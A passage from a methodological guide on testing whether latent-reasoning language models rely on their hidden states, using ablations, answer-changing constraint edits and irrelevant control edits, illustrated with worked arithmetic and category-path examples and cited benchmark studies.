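| Exact zeros | 1% | 9% |

The latent states also barely varied from board to board, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Within one board, the four states had similarities of only 0.31 to 0.64. The model had learned four distinct states and produced them in nearly the same sequence whatever the position.

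Kshirsagar finds no evidence that legal play depends on the content of the latent states. A larger run on 1,000 positions, using the model after reinforcement learning, supports this. Removing the states or replacing them with padding reduced legal play by a small but statistically significant amount, while replacing them with the average vector or the random vectors still made no detectable difference. The model may therefore benefit slightly from having something familiar where the latent states normally go.

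Totals can hide changes in individual answers, though. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose the same move with random vectors as with its own latent states on only 82% of boards, although the share of legal moves stayed at 48%. The random vectors may have changed the choice only where moves were nearly tied, but a tester should compare answers question by question. The study also covers only one training run, and the model played poorly. It matched a chess engine's top choice about 10% of the time, roughly what random legal moves would achieve. A model that plays well might use its latent states differently.

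Kshirsagar discusses Switch, a latent reasoning model for mathematics. Its developers tested only problems that Switch had solved using its latent steps. Accuracy on those problems fell from 100% to 33.3% when they replaced the latent states with zeros, by 19.0 points when they skipped the latent steps, and by 9.5 points when they replaced the states with random vectors of matching length. They concluded that the latent steps matter. However, any disturbance can only lower a score that starts at 100%, so part of the 9.5-point loss may be ordinary instability. Testing on all questions, including those the model first got wrong, avoids this problem.

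### Why a model may not need its latent states

A model that answers without latent states may still have reasoned. The whole question passes through all the model's layers before it produces the first latent state. In Tom's question, one layer could combine "Tom is a terpus" with "Every terpus is a brimpus", and a later layer could add "Every brimpus is a lempus". The model would then have the answer by the end of the question.

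Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results on ProsQA fit this account. With no latent states, the average probability of the model's final answer was already close to 1. Hao and colleagues had found that Coconut's first latent state usually favours one category, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe identified this category as the model's final answer. Aswal and colleagues' experiments with restored states also suggest that the model relies on the question's positions for this task.

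But the model might have used a shortcut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a simple rule solves every PrOntoQA question: start from the named individual and keep moving to the category with the most onward links. In one question, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Vumpus has two onward links and lorpus has one, so the rule gives vumpus, which is correct. A model could follow this rule by counting how often the question mentions each category. Removing the latent states can't show whether the model counts mentions or follows the path, but a tester can distinguish the two by editing the question to change the counts while keeping the path the same.

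The chess model could also work out the move after its latent states, while it writes the last three parts of its explanation.

A model can also ignore its latent states because they offer nothing it can't easily get from its input. Viveiros and colleagues suspected this of their image models, since a close-up of part of a picture adds little when the model can see the whole picture. To test this, they trained LanteRn on pictures with the relevant area covered, so that only the target vectors contained it. Accuracy was 75% with the correct target vectors and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. When nothing was covered, replacing the targets had made almost no difference.

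LanteRn was then trained on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, with a picture of the rotated shape as the helper image. It learned to use good latent states but not to produce them. It scored 86% when given the correct target vectors, but only 33% with the latent states it produced itself. Guessing would score 25%.

How a model was first trained may also matter. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite work by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found that models trained from scratch to use latent states search several paths in parallel on ProsQA, while existing models adapted to latent reasoning do not. A tester therefore has to run these checks on the exact model being studied. Jin and colleagues repeat a noise-replacement check during training because a model's use of its states can change over time.

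### What to do after each result

The two checks have four possible combined results:

- If the states differ between questions and accuracy falls under several uninformative replacements, the tester can go ahead with matched edits and record the latent states. Coconut and CODI on GSM8k-Aug are the clearest examples, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe limited their decoding of reasoning steps to that dataset for this reason.
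- If the states differ but accuracy holds, as with Coconut on ProsQA, the edits are still worth running. The tester should record hidden states near the end of the question, where the model may have done the work.
- If the states hardly differ and accuracy holds, as with the chess model, there is little point in measuring how the latent states respond to small edits. The tester can study the question's positions or any later written reasoning, or look for a task on which the model does use its latent states.
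- If the states hardly differ but accuracy falls, the tester should try a gentler replacement, such as latent states from another question. If accuracy recovers, the model only needed something familiar in those positions. If it stays low, the small differences between states may matter, and the edits need a measurement sensitive enough to detect them.

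## Writing edits that should change the reasoning

A constraint edit is most useful when the tester knows beforehand how it should affect each step of the solution. Predicting only that the latent states will change is too vague, because almost any edit changes them a little. In Carmen's problem, the tester can make a much more exact prediction.

### One changed number, several predictions

The tester can prepare an edit as follows:

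1. Write out the solution step by step, noting which facts each step uses.
2. Choose one fact that the solution needs.
3. Change it as little as possible and leave the other wording alone.
4. Recompute every step with a solver, which is a program that finds the correct result. For a word problem this is ordinary arithmetic, and for a category puzzle it is a search for a path.
5. Before running the model, record which intermediate results should change, what their new values should be, and which should stay the same.

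Suppose the tester changes Carmen's 8 sudokus to 9.

| Step | 8 sudokus | 9 sudokus | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on crosswords | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 | Stays the same |
| Time on sudokus | 5 × 8 = 40 | 5 × 9 = 45 | Changes |
| Total | 30 + 40 = 70 | 30 + 45 = 75 | Changes |

A single edit therefore lets the tester check for two changes and for one value that should stay the same, the crossword time. That value matters because a general disturbance would probably affect it too.

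Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for these numbers in a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut. They passed each latent state through the model's output layer to see which tokens ranked highest. For the original problem, the top token was 30 at an early latent state, 40 at a later one, and 70 at the end of the latent phase. If the model solves the edited problem in the same order, the tester should find 30, 45 and 75 at those positions.

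A replacement number is a poor choice if it makes two subtotals equal. With 6 sudokus, both subtotals would be 30, and with 4 crosswords, both would be 40. The tester could then find the right number in a latent state without knowing which subtotal it was. To avoid this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe limited their editing experiment to 460 test problems in which all the numbers in the question and solution are different. They also required every step to have one definite result and to depend on at least one number in the question, directly or through earlier steps. Editing the question can't change the result of a step that uses only general knowledge, such as multiplying 24 hours by 7 days.

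A model may also solve the problem in a way the tester didn't list. One crossword takes Carmen as long as two sudokus, so her weekend's puzzles take as long as 14 sudokus, and 14 × 5 = 70. A model that used this method would never compute 30 or 40.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a similar case in a problem about crabs. Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 36 and Rani has 46. The reference solution adds Bo's and Monic's crabs to get 76 before adding Rani's, but the model seemed to add all three numbers at once. A tester who expected to see 76 change would have wrongly marked the model as unresponsive. It is safer to list several valid solutions and give most weight to results that all of them share.

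### Telling two calculations apart

Sometimes two different calculations give the same intermediate number, and only some edits let the tester tell them apart. In another of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. The solution is 22 − 5 = 17, then 22 + 17 = 39, then 39 × 10 = 390.

In a Llama model trained with CODI, the top number for one latent state was 17. This could be Izzy's medal count, 22 − 5, but 5 + 22 − 10 also equals 17. The table shows what each calculation would give after each of three separate edits, and what the researchers found.

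| Edit | Prediction from 22 − 5 | Prediction from 5 + 22 − 10 | Top number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Both calculations give 18 when 22 is changed, so that edit can't tell them apart. The edits to the other two numbers can, and both results favour 22 − 5.

The middle row also shows why a tester should record every step. With Izzy 6 medals behind, the latent state changed correctly to 16. But a later state gave the total as 40 instead of 38, and the model answered 400 instead of 380. A tester who checked only the answer would have missed that part of the hidden reasoning had followed the edit.

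### Which steps change, and whether the answer does

Constraint edits differ in how much of the solution they change. The full question about Tom also includes the statements "Every gerpus is a brimpus", "Every shumpus is a rorpus" and "Every rorpus is a scrompus". These allow three quite different edits, each to a single sentence.

| What changes | New sentence | Path from Tom | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
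| Nothing (original question) | None | terpus → brimpus → lempus | lempus |
| Steps and answer | "Tom is a shumpus" | shumpus → rorpus → scrompus | scrompus |
| Steps, but not the answer | "Tom is a gerpus" | gerpus → brimpus → lempus | lempus |
| Only the last step | "Every brimpus is a scrompus" | terpus → brimpus → scrompus | scrompus |

Making Tom a shumpus replaces every category on the path, so we should see a large response both from a model that follows the path in its latent states and from one whose latent states hold only the final answer.

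Making Tom a gerpus distinguishes a state that holds his first category from one that holds only the answer. The first should change from terpus to gerpus, while the second should barely change. The expected change is smaller, though, because the rest of the path stays the same.

When an edit changes only the last step, any states that hold terpus and brimpus should not change. Similarly, changing 10 to 20 in Ali's problem leaves 17 and 39 as they are and changes only the answer, from 390 to 780. A correct response to such an edit is weak evidence that the model tracks the earlier steps, because the edit doesn't change them.

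These predictions cover only the path to the answer. If a model also explores dead ends, the solver should list every category that Tom can reach. For example, when Tom is a gerpus, he is no longer a fompus, because he belonged to that category only through terpus.

### How Jin and colleagues edit ProsQA

Jin and colleagues wrote a program that tries to reverse the answer to a ProsQA question by changing one sentence. It works as follows:

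1. Take the last link on the solution path and redirect it to the other candidate answer.
2. Run a breadth-first search from the named individual. Accept the edit only if the search no longer reaches the original answer and does reach the other candidate.
3. If the edit fails, look for bridges. A bridge is a link whose removal cuts the individual off from the original answer. The program finds them by removing each link on a route to the answer and searching again.
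4. Redirect each bridge to the other candidate in turn, and accept the first edit that passes the same search test.
5. Rewrite the sentence for that link, leaving all the other statements and the final question unchanged. If no edit passes, discard the question.

For Tom, the program would first try the last-step edit in the table above, which passes because the search reaches scrompus but not lempus.

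Suppose someone had changed "Every terpus is a brimpus" to "Every terpus is a scrompus" instead. Tom would become a scrompus but would still be a lempus, because every terpus is a gerpus and every gerpus is a brimpus. Both answers would be correct. An editor working by hand could easily miss this indirect route among 23 statements, so the search is necessary.

The program produced 405 pairs from 500 test questions. It redirected the last link in 335 of them and an earlier bridge in the other 70. In the remaining 95 questions, no single change can cut off the answer because every link on every route to it can be bypassed. Jin and colleagues could have edited several sentences at once but chose to limit each edit to one.

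Detours are common because the networks are dense. A tree joining 23 names and categories would need only 22 links, but the average question has 36, leaving about 14 that can form alternative routes.

Discarding questions with detours makes the set slightly harder, as measured by path length.

| Steps in the solution | Test questions | Accepted pairs | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 202 | 135 | 66.8% |
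| 4 | 217 | 191 | 88.0% |
| 5 | 69 | 67 | 97.1% |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 100% |

Of the 95 discarded questions, 67 have three-step solutions. This may be because an answer with many routes to it is likely to have a short one, and because a longer path has more links that could be bridges. Discarding the 95 questions raises the average solution length only from 3.78 to 3.89 steps, so the distortion is minor.

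Losing the questions with several routes seems more serious, because those questions would be a good place to look for the breadth-first search that Hao and colleagues attributed to Coconut. Still, the program chooses pairs without using any model's predictions, so Jin and colleagues could compare all their models fairly on the same 405 pairs.

The edits have two limitations. About 83% of them change only the last step, so they provide little evidence of whether a model tracks the earlier ones. Redirecting an earlier bridge changes more of the path but also shortens it. For example, if the third link of a five-step path is a bridge, redirecting it means the individual reaches the new answer in three steps.

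A model can also pass this test by using a shortcut. In Tom's original question, one statement mentions lempus and one mentions scrompus. After the edit, none mentions lempus and two mention scrompus, so a model that chose the candidate with more mentions would switch to the correct answer without following any path. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a high score could reflect a shortcut, so low scores are more informative. For example, their GPT-2 Coconut model switched to the new answer on only 17% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

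A tester can remove this clue by making Tom a shumpus, which reverses the answer without changing how often either candidate appears. The tester can instead swap the endings of two statements, giving "Every brimpus is a scrompus" and "Every rorpus is a lempus". This also keeps the counts equal, but it requires editing a second sentence.

### Changing the arithmetic but not the answer

Changing any single number in Carmen's problem changes the total, so the tester has to change two numbers together to keep it at 70. If crosswords take 18 minutes and sudokus take 2, the subtotals become 18 × 3 = 54 and 2 × 8 = 16, which still add up to 70. This edit is better than the earlier example of 2 crosswords and 10 sudokus, because that one makes the number 10 appear twice in the question.

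Alternatively, the tester could ask whether Carmen spends more than an hour on her puzzles. Changing 8 sudokus to 9 would then change the subtotal and the total, but the answer would still be "yes".

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) used compensating numbers to separate two ways a number can influence a model's answer. A number should affect the answer by changing the correct result, but it may also affect the answer independently of that result, for example because the model saw certain numbers more often in training.

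They write *N* for the numbers in a problem, *G* for the correct result and *R* for the model's answer. *P* and *P′* are the probabilities the model gives to possible answers before and after an edit, and δ measures the difference between them. In the simplest version, δ is 1 if the model's top answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. The two effects are averages over many edits:

total effect of *N* = average of δ(*P*, *P′*) when the new numbers can be anything in the allowed range

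direct effect of *N* = average of δ(*P*, *P′*) when the new numbers must give the same *G*

For example, one problem describes a school with 13 buildings of 10 classrooms each. Changing this to 65 buildings of 2 classrooms each keeps the result at 130, so any change in the model's answer counts towards the direct effect. A model that reasons well should have a large total effect and a small direct effect.

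Stolfo and colleagues treat wording similarly. They replace a problem about 6 cases of 17 T-shirts with one about 17 friends who each need 6 roller-coaster tickets, which changes the story but keeps the calculation, 17 × 6 = 102. They compare this with replacements that may also change the operation, such as from 23 − 6 to 23 + 6. They could not measure the effect of the operation alone, because changing it nearly always means changing the words too. Constraint edits have the same problem when they change "5 fewer" to "5 more", which alters both the arithmetic and the wording. Changing 5 to 6 avoids this because the wording stays the same.

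The models in this work are now old, but one result is a useful warning that a model's answer can be very unstable even when the correct answer stays the same. On problems with two numbers, GPT-3 Davinci-003 changed its answer after 17% of the edits that changed the numbers but not the correct answer. On problems with three numbers, it did so after 87%.

Stolfo and colleagues count any such change as an error because they look only at answers. Hidden states need a different standard. When Carmen's puzzle times change to 18 and 2 minutes, the answer should stay at 70, but states that hold the subtotals should change to 54 and 16. If a tester counted every response to this edit as an error, a model would score worse for following the arithmetic.

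Stolfo and colleagues also ran their edits on problems with the final question removed. The total and direct effects became about equal, as they would if the model were guessing. This suggests their measurements didn't come from patterns in the stories alone. Removing the question is also an easy check to run on other arithmetic edits.

### Reversing a constraint

In ordering puzzles and logic problems, the facts to edit are usually relations between things. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, automated these edits. They start with each problem in formal notation. A program replaces one relation, such as "greater than" with "less than", and a solver works out the new answer. A language model then rewrites the matching sentence, using the original as a guide, so "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes "The blue book is to the left of the yellow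 book".

The rewriting would be hard to do with a fixed rule, because "less than" might mean "to the left of" in one puzzle and "older than" in another. Three annotators checked 90 rewritten sentences, and a majority accepted 89 of them. The other was wrong because the formal version had misrepresented the original sentence.

For Logical Deduction, a set of ordering puzzles, this produced 123 single edits that kept the answer and 157 that changed it. For FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday language, the numbers were 68 and 50.

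Edits that keep the answer need care because they may change only a statement that the reasoning doesn't need. Suppose a puzzle says that the red book is to the right of both the yellow and the blue book, and that the blue book is to the right of the yellow one. If the question asks which book is furthest right, the answer is red. Reversing the order of blue and yellow keeps that answer, but the question can be answered without knowing their order.

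The same is true whenever a tester replaces a statement with its exact opposite and the answer stays the same. One of the two versions must be true, and both lead to the same answer, so the other statements are enough to determine the answer. A model that works out the full order will go from yellow, blue, red to blue, yellow, red, while a model that looks only for the rightmost book has nothing to change. Both are reasoning correctly, so the tester can't say in advance which hidden states should change. If the question asks for the leftmost book instead, the same reversal changes the answer from yellow to blue, so it is a clear constraint edit.

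To change a necessary step without changing the answer, the tester has to replace the fact with a different one that leads to the same answer, such as making Tom a gerpus instead of a terpus. The solver should then compare the steps themselves. Thatikonda and colleagues used the length of the formal proof as a rough measure of whether a series of answer-preserving edits had changed the reasoning. The solver could measure the length for only some of the problems, and it changed in only 15. But proofs of the same length can have different steps, since Tom's path has three steps whether he is a terpus or a gerpus.

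Thatikonda and colleagues also tested seven open models, all of which wrote out their reasoning. On FOLIO, single edits that kept the answer the same changed each model's accuracy by less than 6 points. Edits that changed the answer lowered accuracy by 16 to 29 points for six of the seven models. The models may have been recalling answers to familiar problems, but the new versions may also have been harder. Qwen3-4B lost about 23 points but gave the original answer to only 16% of the altered problems, so Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that difficulty may better explain its drop.

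### Odd problems, difficulty and tokens

A solver can confirm that an edited problem has an answer even when the edit has made the problem strange. One of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples concerns a farm with 120 watermelons. Ashlyn harvests 30% of them, then three quarters of the rest, which leaves 21. If a tester changes 30% to 35%, 19.5 watermelons are left. The calculation is valid, but the model may respond to the half watermelon as well as to the new percentage. The simplest fix is to require whole, positive results at every step.

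Logical edits can go wrong in similar ways. Reversing one statement in an ordering puzzle may make it contradict the others or leave several orders possible. An edit can also produce a sentence that makes no sense. Thatikonda and colleagues did not change "and" to "or" in FOLIO because some of its statements use "and" to describe a single thing, such as something that is a game and is *The Legend of Zelda*.

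Differences in difficulty are harder to remove. Carmen's original results are 30, 40 and 70, while the edited ones include 45 and 75. Stolfo and colleagues found that a small version of GPT-2 was biased towards round results such as 10, 20 and 30. Such a model might fail on the edited problem because 75 is a less familiar answer, even if its reasoning accounted for the extra sudoku. Running half the edits in the opposite direction, from 9 sudokus to 8, would help reveal this bias.

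Jin and colleagues checked that the ProsQA question generator could have produced each of their edited networks, apart from the order of the items. They accept that the edited questions may still differ from those the models usually saw in training, which could explain some of the failures.

The last common problem is how the model divides text into tokens. Stolfo and colleagues used only numbers up to 300 so that most of their models would treat each number as one token. The original LLaMA models split numbers into separate digits, which ruled out one of the probability measures. Splitting numbers could also hide a correct response to an edit, because a tester who looks only at the first digit would miss a change from 70 to 75.

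The edit can also change the length of the input. If a model tokenizes numbers digit by digit, changing 8 sudokus to 12 adds a token and shifts everything after it by one position. Invented words can cause the same problem, since a model may split "lempus" and "scrompus" into different numbers of tokens. The tester should run both versions of the question through the model's tokenizer and choose another replacement if the lengths differ.

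## Writing edits that should leave the reasoning unchanged

An irrelevant edit shows how far the hidden states move when the solution should stay the same. If it changes the text more than the constraint edit does, a model that follows the problem may look unselective, and if it changes the text less, almost any model will look selective. The table lists five kinds of irrelevant edit, from the weakest control to the strongest.

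| Edit | Example | What it holds fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Carmen needs 10 minutes per crossword" | Facts, numbers and answer | Changes wording, order and length |
| New name | "Carmen" becomes "Maria" | Sentences and numbers | Doesn't test the response to a number |
| Added sentence | "Carmen's sister is 12 years old." | All the original text | Adds tokens and shifts later ones |
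| Changed fact off the solution path | "Every shumpus is a timpus" becomes "Every shumpus is a scrompus" | Length and sentence form | The model may have reason to explore the fact |
| Changed number that the solution never uses | 6 cups of tea become 7 | Everything except one number | Needs an unused number in every version |

The order is only rough. For example, a new name changes a question's length less than an added sentence does, but the added sentence can contain a number.

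### Paraphrases and a paired test of answers

A paraphrase can replace nearly every token in the question. Even if a model solves both versions perfectly, its hidden states might therefore change more after a paraphrase than after an edit from 8 sudokus to 9. This is why paraphrases are a poor control for hidden states, though they work reasonably well for answers.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, paired writing edits with number edits. They had found that some models could answer school mathematics questions without writing any steps, and wanted to know whether the models had computed the answers or memorised them. They tested the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. These models normally write out their reasoning, so any hidden reasoning happens within the forward pass.

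The questions came from MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. For each model and language, Liu and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts with its reasoning section left empty. They then made two versions of each:

- NumEdit changes exactly one number. A program skips years, ordinals and fractions, then adds 1 to a 0, 1 or 2, and adds 1 or 2 to any other whole number. Decimals go up by 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on their size.
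- The paraphrase comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions to keep the language, the facts and every number. A program checks that the numbers match and requests another version if they don't.

A model that has memorised the answer should repeat it after the number edit and might fail on the paraphrase, whereas a model that works out the answer should change it after the number edit and still get the paraphrase right. The table gives the English result, with the range across all eleven languages in brackets. A question counts if any of ten attempts gives the answer named in the column heading.

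| Model | Written reasoning | Number edit: repeats the original answer | Paraphrase: gives the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | No | 31% (29–52%) | 70% (45–74%) |
| 7 billion | Yes | 25% (16–32%) | 100% (35–100%) |
| 14 billion | No | 27% (27–47%) | 86% (55–86%) |
| 14 billion | Yes | 16% (12–28%) | 100% (54–100%) |
| 32 billion | No | 32% (27–47%) | 81% (76–91%) |
| 32 billion | Yes | 20% (16–26%) | 99% (78–99%) |

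Liu and colleagues conclude that the models partly memorise but largely recompute their answers. In every language, writing out the reasoning made all three models less likely to repeat the old answer. Their conclusion is plausible, but the figures are hard to read exactly.

About 10% of the number edits left the correct answer unchanged, judging by Gemini's own solutions to both versions. Some of the repeated answers were therefore correct, and Liu and colleagues treat the repeat rate as an upper limit on memorisation. A program that picks a number to change without checking how the solution uses it will sometimes make an irrelevant edit by accident.

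The paraphrase figures probably overstate the harm from rewording. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, ten new attempts at the identical question would produce at least one correct answer only about 65% of the time. Some of the loss in the rows without written reasoning could therefore be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues measured only answers on these edits, so the results don't show how far either edit moved the hidden states. Comparing the two edits on that measure would not be fair, because one changes a single number and the other rewrites the question.

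### Changed names

Replacing a name leaves the rest of the wording and the arithmetic unchanged. If the old and new names have the same number of tokens, all the other tokens also keep their positions. Even so, changing names can affect accuracy. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Accuracy varied noticeably between sets of versions when only names and similar words changed, and it varied more when the numbers changed.

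More importantly, changing a name can't expose states that only copy numbers. To detect those states, the tester needs an irrelevant edit that also changes a number.

### Added sentences

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the GSM-IC test set by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. For a problem about the price of fairground rides, the sentence might mention a neighbour's daily trip to the bus station or someone's shoe size. They made many versions of each problem by varying the sentence's topic, whether its characters overlapped with those in the problem, and the size of its number.

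Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 95% of the original problems with written steps, but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. It solved every sampled version for only 6 of the 100 problems. The topic of the added sentence had the largest effect, with accuracy at 63.1% when the sentence stayed on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it didn't. The size of the number in the sentence made less difference, with accuracy at 70.2% for numbers similar to those in the problem and 74.6% for much larger or smaller ones.

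GSM-NoOp, a companion dataset in *GSM-Symbolic*, adds details to math problems that don't change the answer but could mislead a model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini.

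Newer models handle some distractions much better. In *QMFOL* (2026), a set of logic problems, adding 20 distractors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy only from 98.1% to 96.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 99.7% to 98.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell further, from 85.9% to 76.6%. Most of the open models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and several did with 128. However, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules.

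Distractors that resemble the needed facts can still lower accuracy. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) compared similar and dissimilar distractors in open models. Average accuracy on mathematics was 79.7% with similar distractors and 87.8% with dissimilar ones, while accuracy on analogies was 21.0% and 52.3%, respectively. On a third task, accuracy was slightly higher with similar distractors. In *DAGGER* (2026), which uses mathematics problems in Bangla, the most disruptive distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the main person or thing in the problem. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, lost 14 to 20 points across *DAGGER*'s distractor tests.

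Written reasoning doesn't remove the problem either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding a red herring to graduate economics questions lowered models' scores by about 12 points, whether or not the models reasoned by default.

These experiments are flawed as tests of hidden states because adding a sentence changes the question's length as well as its content.

### Why meaningless tokens are a poor control

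Adding meaningless tokens can change what a model is able to do, so it may not separate the effect of length from that of content. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told 13 models to answer immediately and inserted filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it held no information about any particular one.

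With this filler, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Several other models also improved. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gained 10.7 points on arithmetic. But some models gained nothing or did slightly worse, and GPT-5.2 gained 3.0 points on arithmetic but lost 2.3 on multiplication.

The type of filler also affects accuracy. In one set-up, Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised its score by 1.5 points, while adding lists of animals or fruits cut it to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers. For the smaller Qwen3-235B, the fillers that did the most harm when the prompt had no examples gave the best results when it had five or ten. Testers therefore can't assume that a filler that is harmless in one set-up will be harmless in another.

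Fillers can also change behaviour that the main accuracy score does not measure. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It followed this rule for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it. Its multiplication accuracy on the other problems matched its usual accuracy with filler.

Some evidence suggests that the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. In Qwen3-235B, on a task that involved counting variables in code, probes could predict the correct answer from the hidden states at the filler positions, and did so better when the filler was animal names than when it was Fibonacci numbers. But on multiplication without examples, the filler still helped when Baherwani and colleagues prevented its positions from attending to any earlier text, so those positions could not have been used to work on the question. The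 filler may have helped there because extra tokens also shift the positions of later tokens and change how the model spreads its attention.

Repeating the question adds no facts, but it can raise or lower a model's score. In *Think Fast* (2026), when GPT-5.4 answered without written reasoning, repeating the question raised its score by 14 to 22 points on Sally-Anne questions, which ask what a character mistakenly believes, and lowered it by 8 to 12 points on another benchmark.

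Adding a sentence to the question also adds tokens, which could cause a large change in the hidden states even if the sentence's meaning has no effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by including the sentence in every version, including the original, and editing only a detail inside it.

### Facts off the solution path

ProsQA questions already contain many statements that the solution doesn't need, so the tester can change one without adding anything. The safest statement to change is one about a category that Tom never reaches. Jin and colleagues built 345 matched ProsQA edits for their full study.

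*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same control to arithmetic. It represents each problem as a network in which every quantity points to the quantities computed from it. A program finds the path to the quantity to be solved for, then adds quantities off that path.

In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of Meat Markets. The Engineering Campus also has 4 T&T Supermarkets, but no step uses that number, so changing it can't affect the solution.

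The number of Seafood Supermarkets, another off-path quantity, would make a worse control because it is the sum of three quantities on the path. A model that computes everything it can would also update this sum after a constraint edit, making the two kinds of response harder to distinguish.

Distractors in these problems can also disrupt a model's reasoning without changing its final answer. When solutions took five steps, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor, but only 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less, perhaps partly because Yang and colleagues use arithmetic modulo 5, which leaves only five possible answers and makes lucky guesses common.

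### An unused number in every version

The tester can include the unused number in the original version of Carmen's problem. The second sentence becomes "Over the weekend she drank 6 cups of tea and solved 3 crossword puzzles and 8 sudoku puzzles." The rest stays the same, including the final question about how long she spent playing these games.

| Version | Cups of tea | Sudokus | Crossword time | Sudoku time | Total |
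|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 8 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Constraint edit | 6 | 9 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Irrelevant edit | 7 | 8 | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Each edit raises one single-digit number by one. The tea may distract the model, but it appears in all three versions, so its presence can't explain a difference between them. If the states only copy numbers, both edits should change them about equally, but if they follow the arithmetic, the extra sudoku should change them much more.

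The edited number should not repeat another number in the problem or match an intermediate result. Changing Carmen's age from 9 to 8, as in the simpler example earlier, makes 8 appear twice, because she also solves 8 sudokus, and the states might respond to the repetition. Using 6 cups of tea in one version and 7 in the other avoids this, since all the numbers within each version are different and none matches an intermediate result.

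Shi and colleagues' results give some support to this control, because the size of the unused number affected accuracy much less than the topic of the sentence did. But they measured accuracy in older models, so a tester still has to measure how the hidden states respond.

### Matching the two edits

Length is the easiest property to match, using the same tokenizer check as before. Position is harder because the tea comes before the sudokus, which puts the two edited numbers at different distances from the latent states. The tester can put the tea first in half the problems and last in the other half so that distance doesn't favour either edit overall.

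The edits should also change the same kind of token by a similar amount. It would be unfair to pair 8 sudokus becoming 9 with 6 cups of tea becoming 600, because the strange number could disturb the model by itself. With an open model, the tester can measure how unexpected each replacement is:

surprise = −log P(new token | preceding text)

A rare or implausible token has a low probability and so a high surprise. The tester should keep pairs in which the two replacements have similar surprise, and in which the originals do too. For invented categories, it also helps to use words that appear equally often in the question.

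An irrelevant fact is a harder and more informative control when it resembles the facts the solution needs. In a problem about puzzles, a model could dismiss a shoe size as off topic without working out which facts matter. To set aside "Carmen's brother solved 6 sudoku puzzles", the model has to keep track of who solved what.

Changing which number the question needs lets us match the edited token exactly. For example, one version could ask how long Carmen spent on sudokus and another how long she spent on crosswords. Changing 8 sudokus to 9 is then a constraint edit in the first version and an irrelevant edit in the second, with the same token in the same place. Each solution now has only one step, so these versions complement the longer problem but can't replace it.

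In this version, a selective response can appear only in the hidden states from the final question onwards. The model reads from left to right, so its earlier hidden states are identical whichever question follows.

### Checking that an edit is irrelevant

A solver should recompute every step after the edit, because subtotals can change even when the final answer doesn't. The tester should also try several values for any number that is supposed to be irrelevant, and then delete it. If the steps and answer stay the same each time, the solution doesn't depend on that number.

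A person should then read the result, since a formal check can miss odd implications. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. In the added sentence, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. This doesn't affect Jessica's age, which is 24, but it implies that the father was 12 when Jessica was 4, and so 14 when Claire was born, and a model might respond to that oddity.

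Wording can also make a detail relevant by accident. If the tea became "6 jigsaw puzzles" and the question asked about "these games", solving the problem would require a time for each jigsaw. *GSM-Symbolic* describes a useful check for such errors, with a manual review of ten samples from each template and a second review of any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

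Suppose a model has memorised 70 as the answer to Carmen's problem. It will still answer 70 when 6 cups of tea become 7 or when she solves 9 sudokus. A test with only irrelevant edits would give it a perfect score, and so would a test with only paraphrases, as long as the model recognises the problem.

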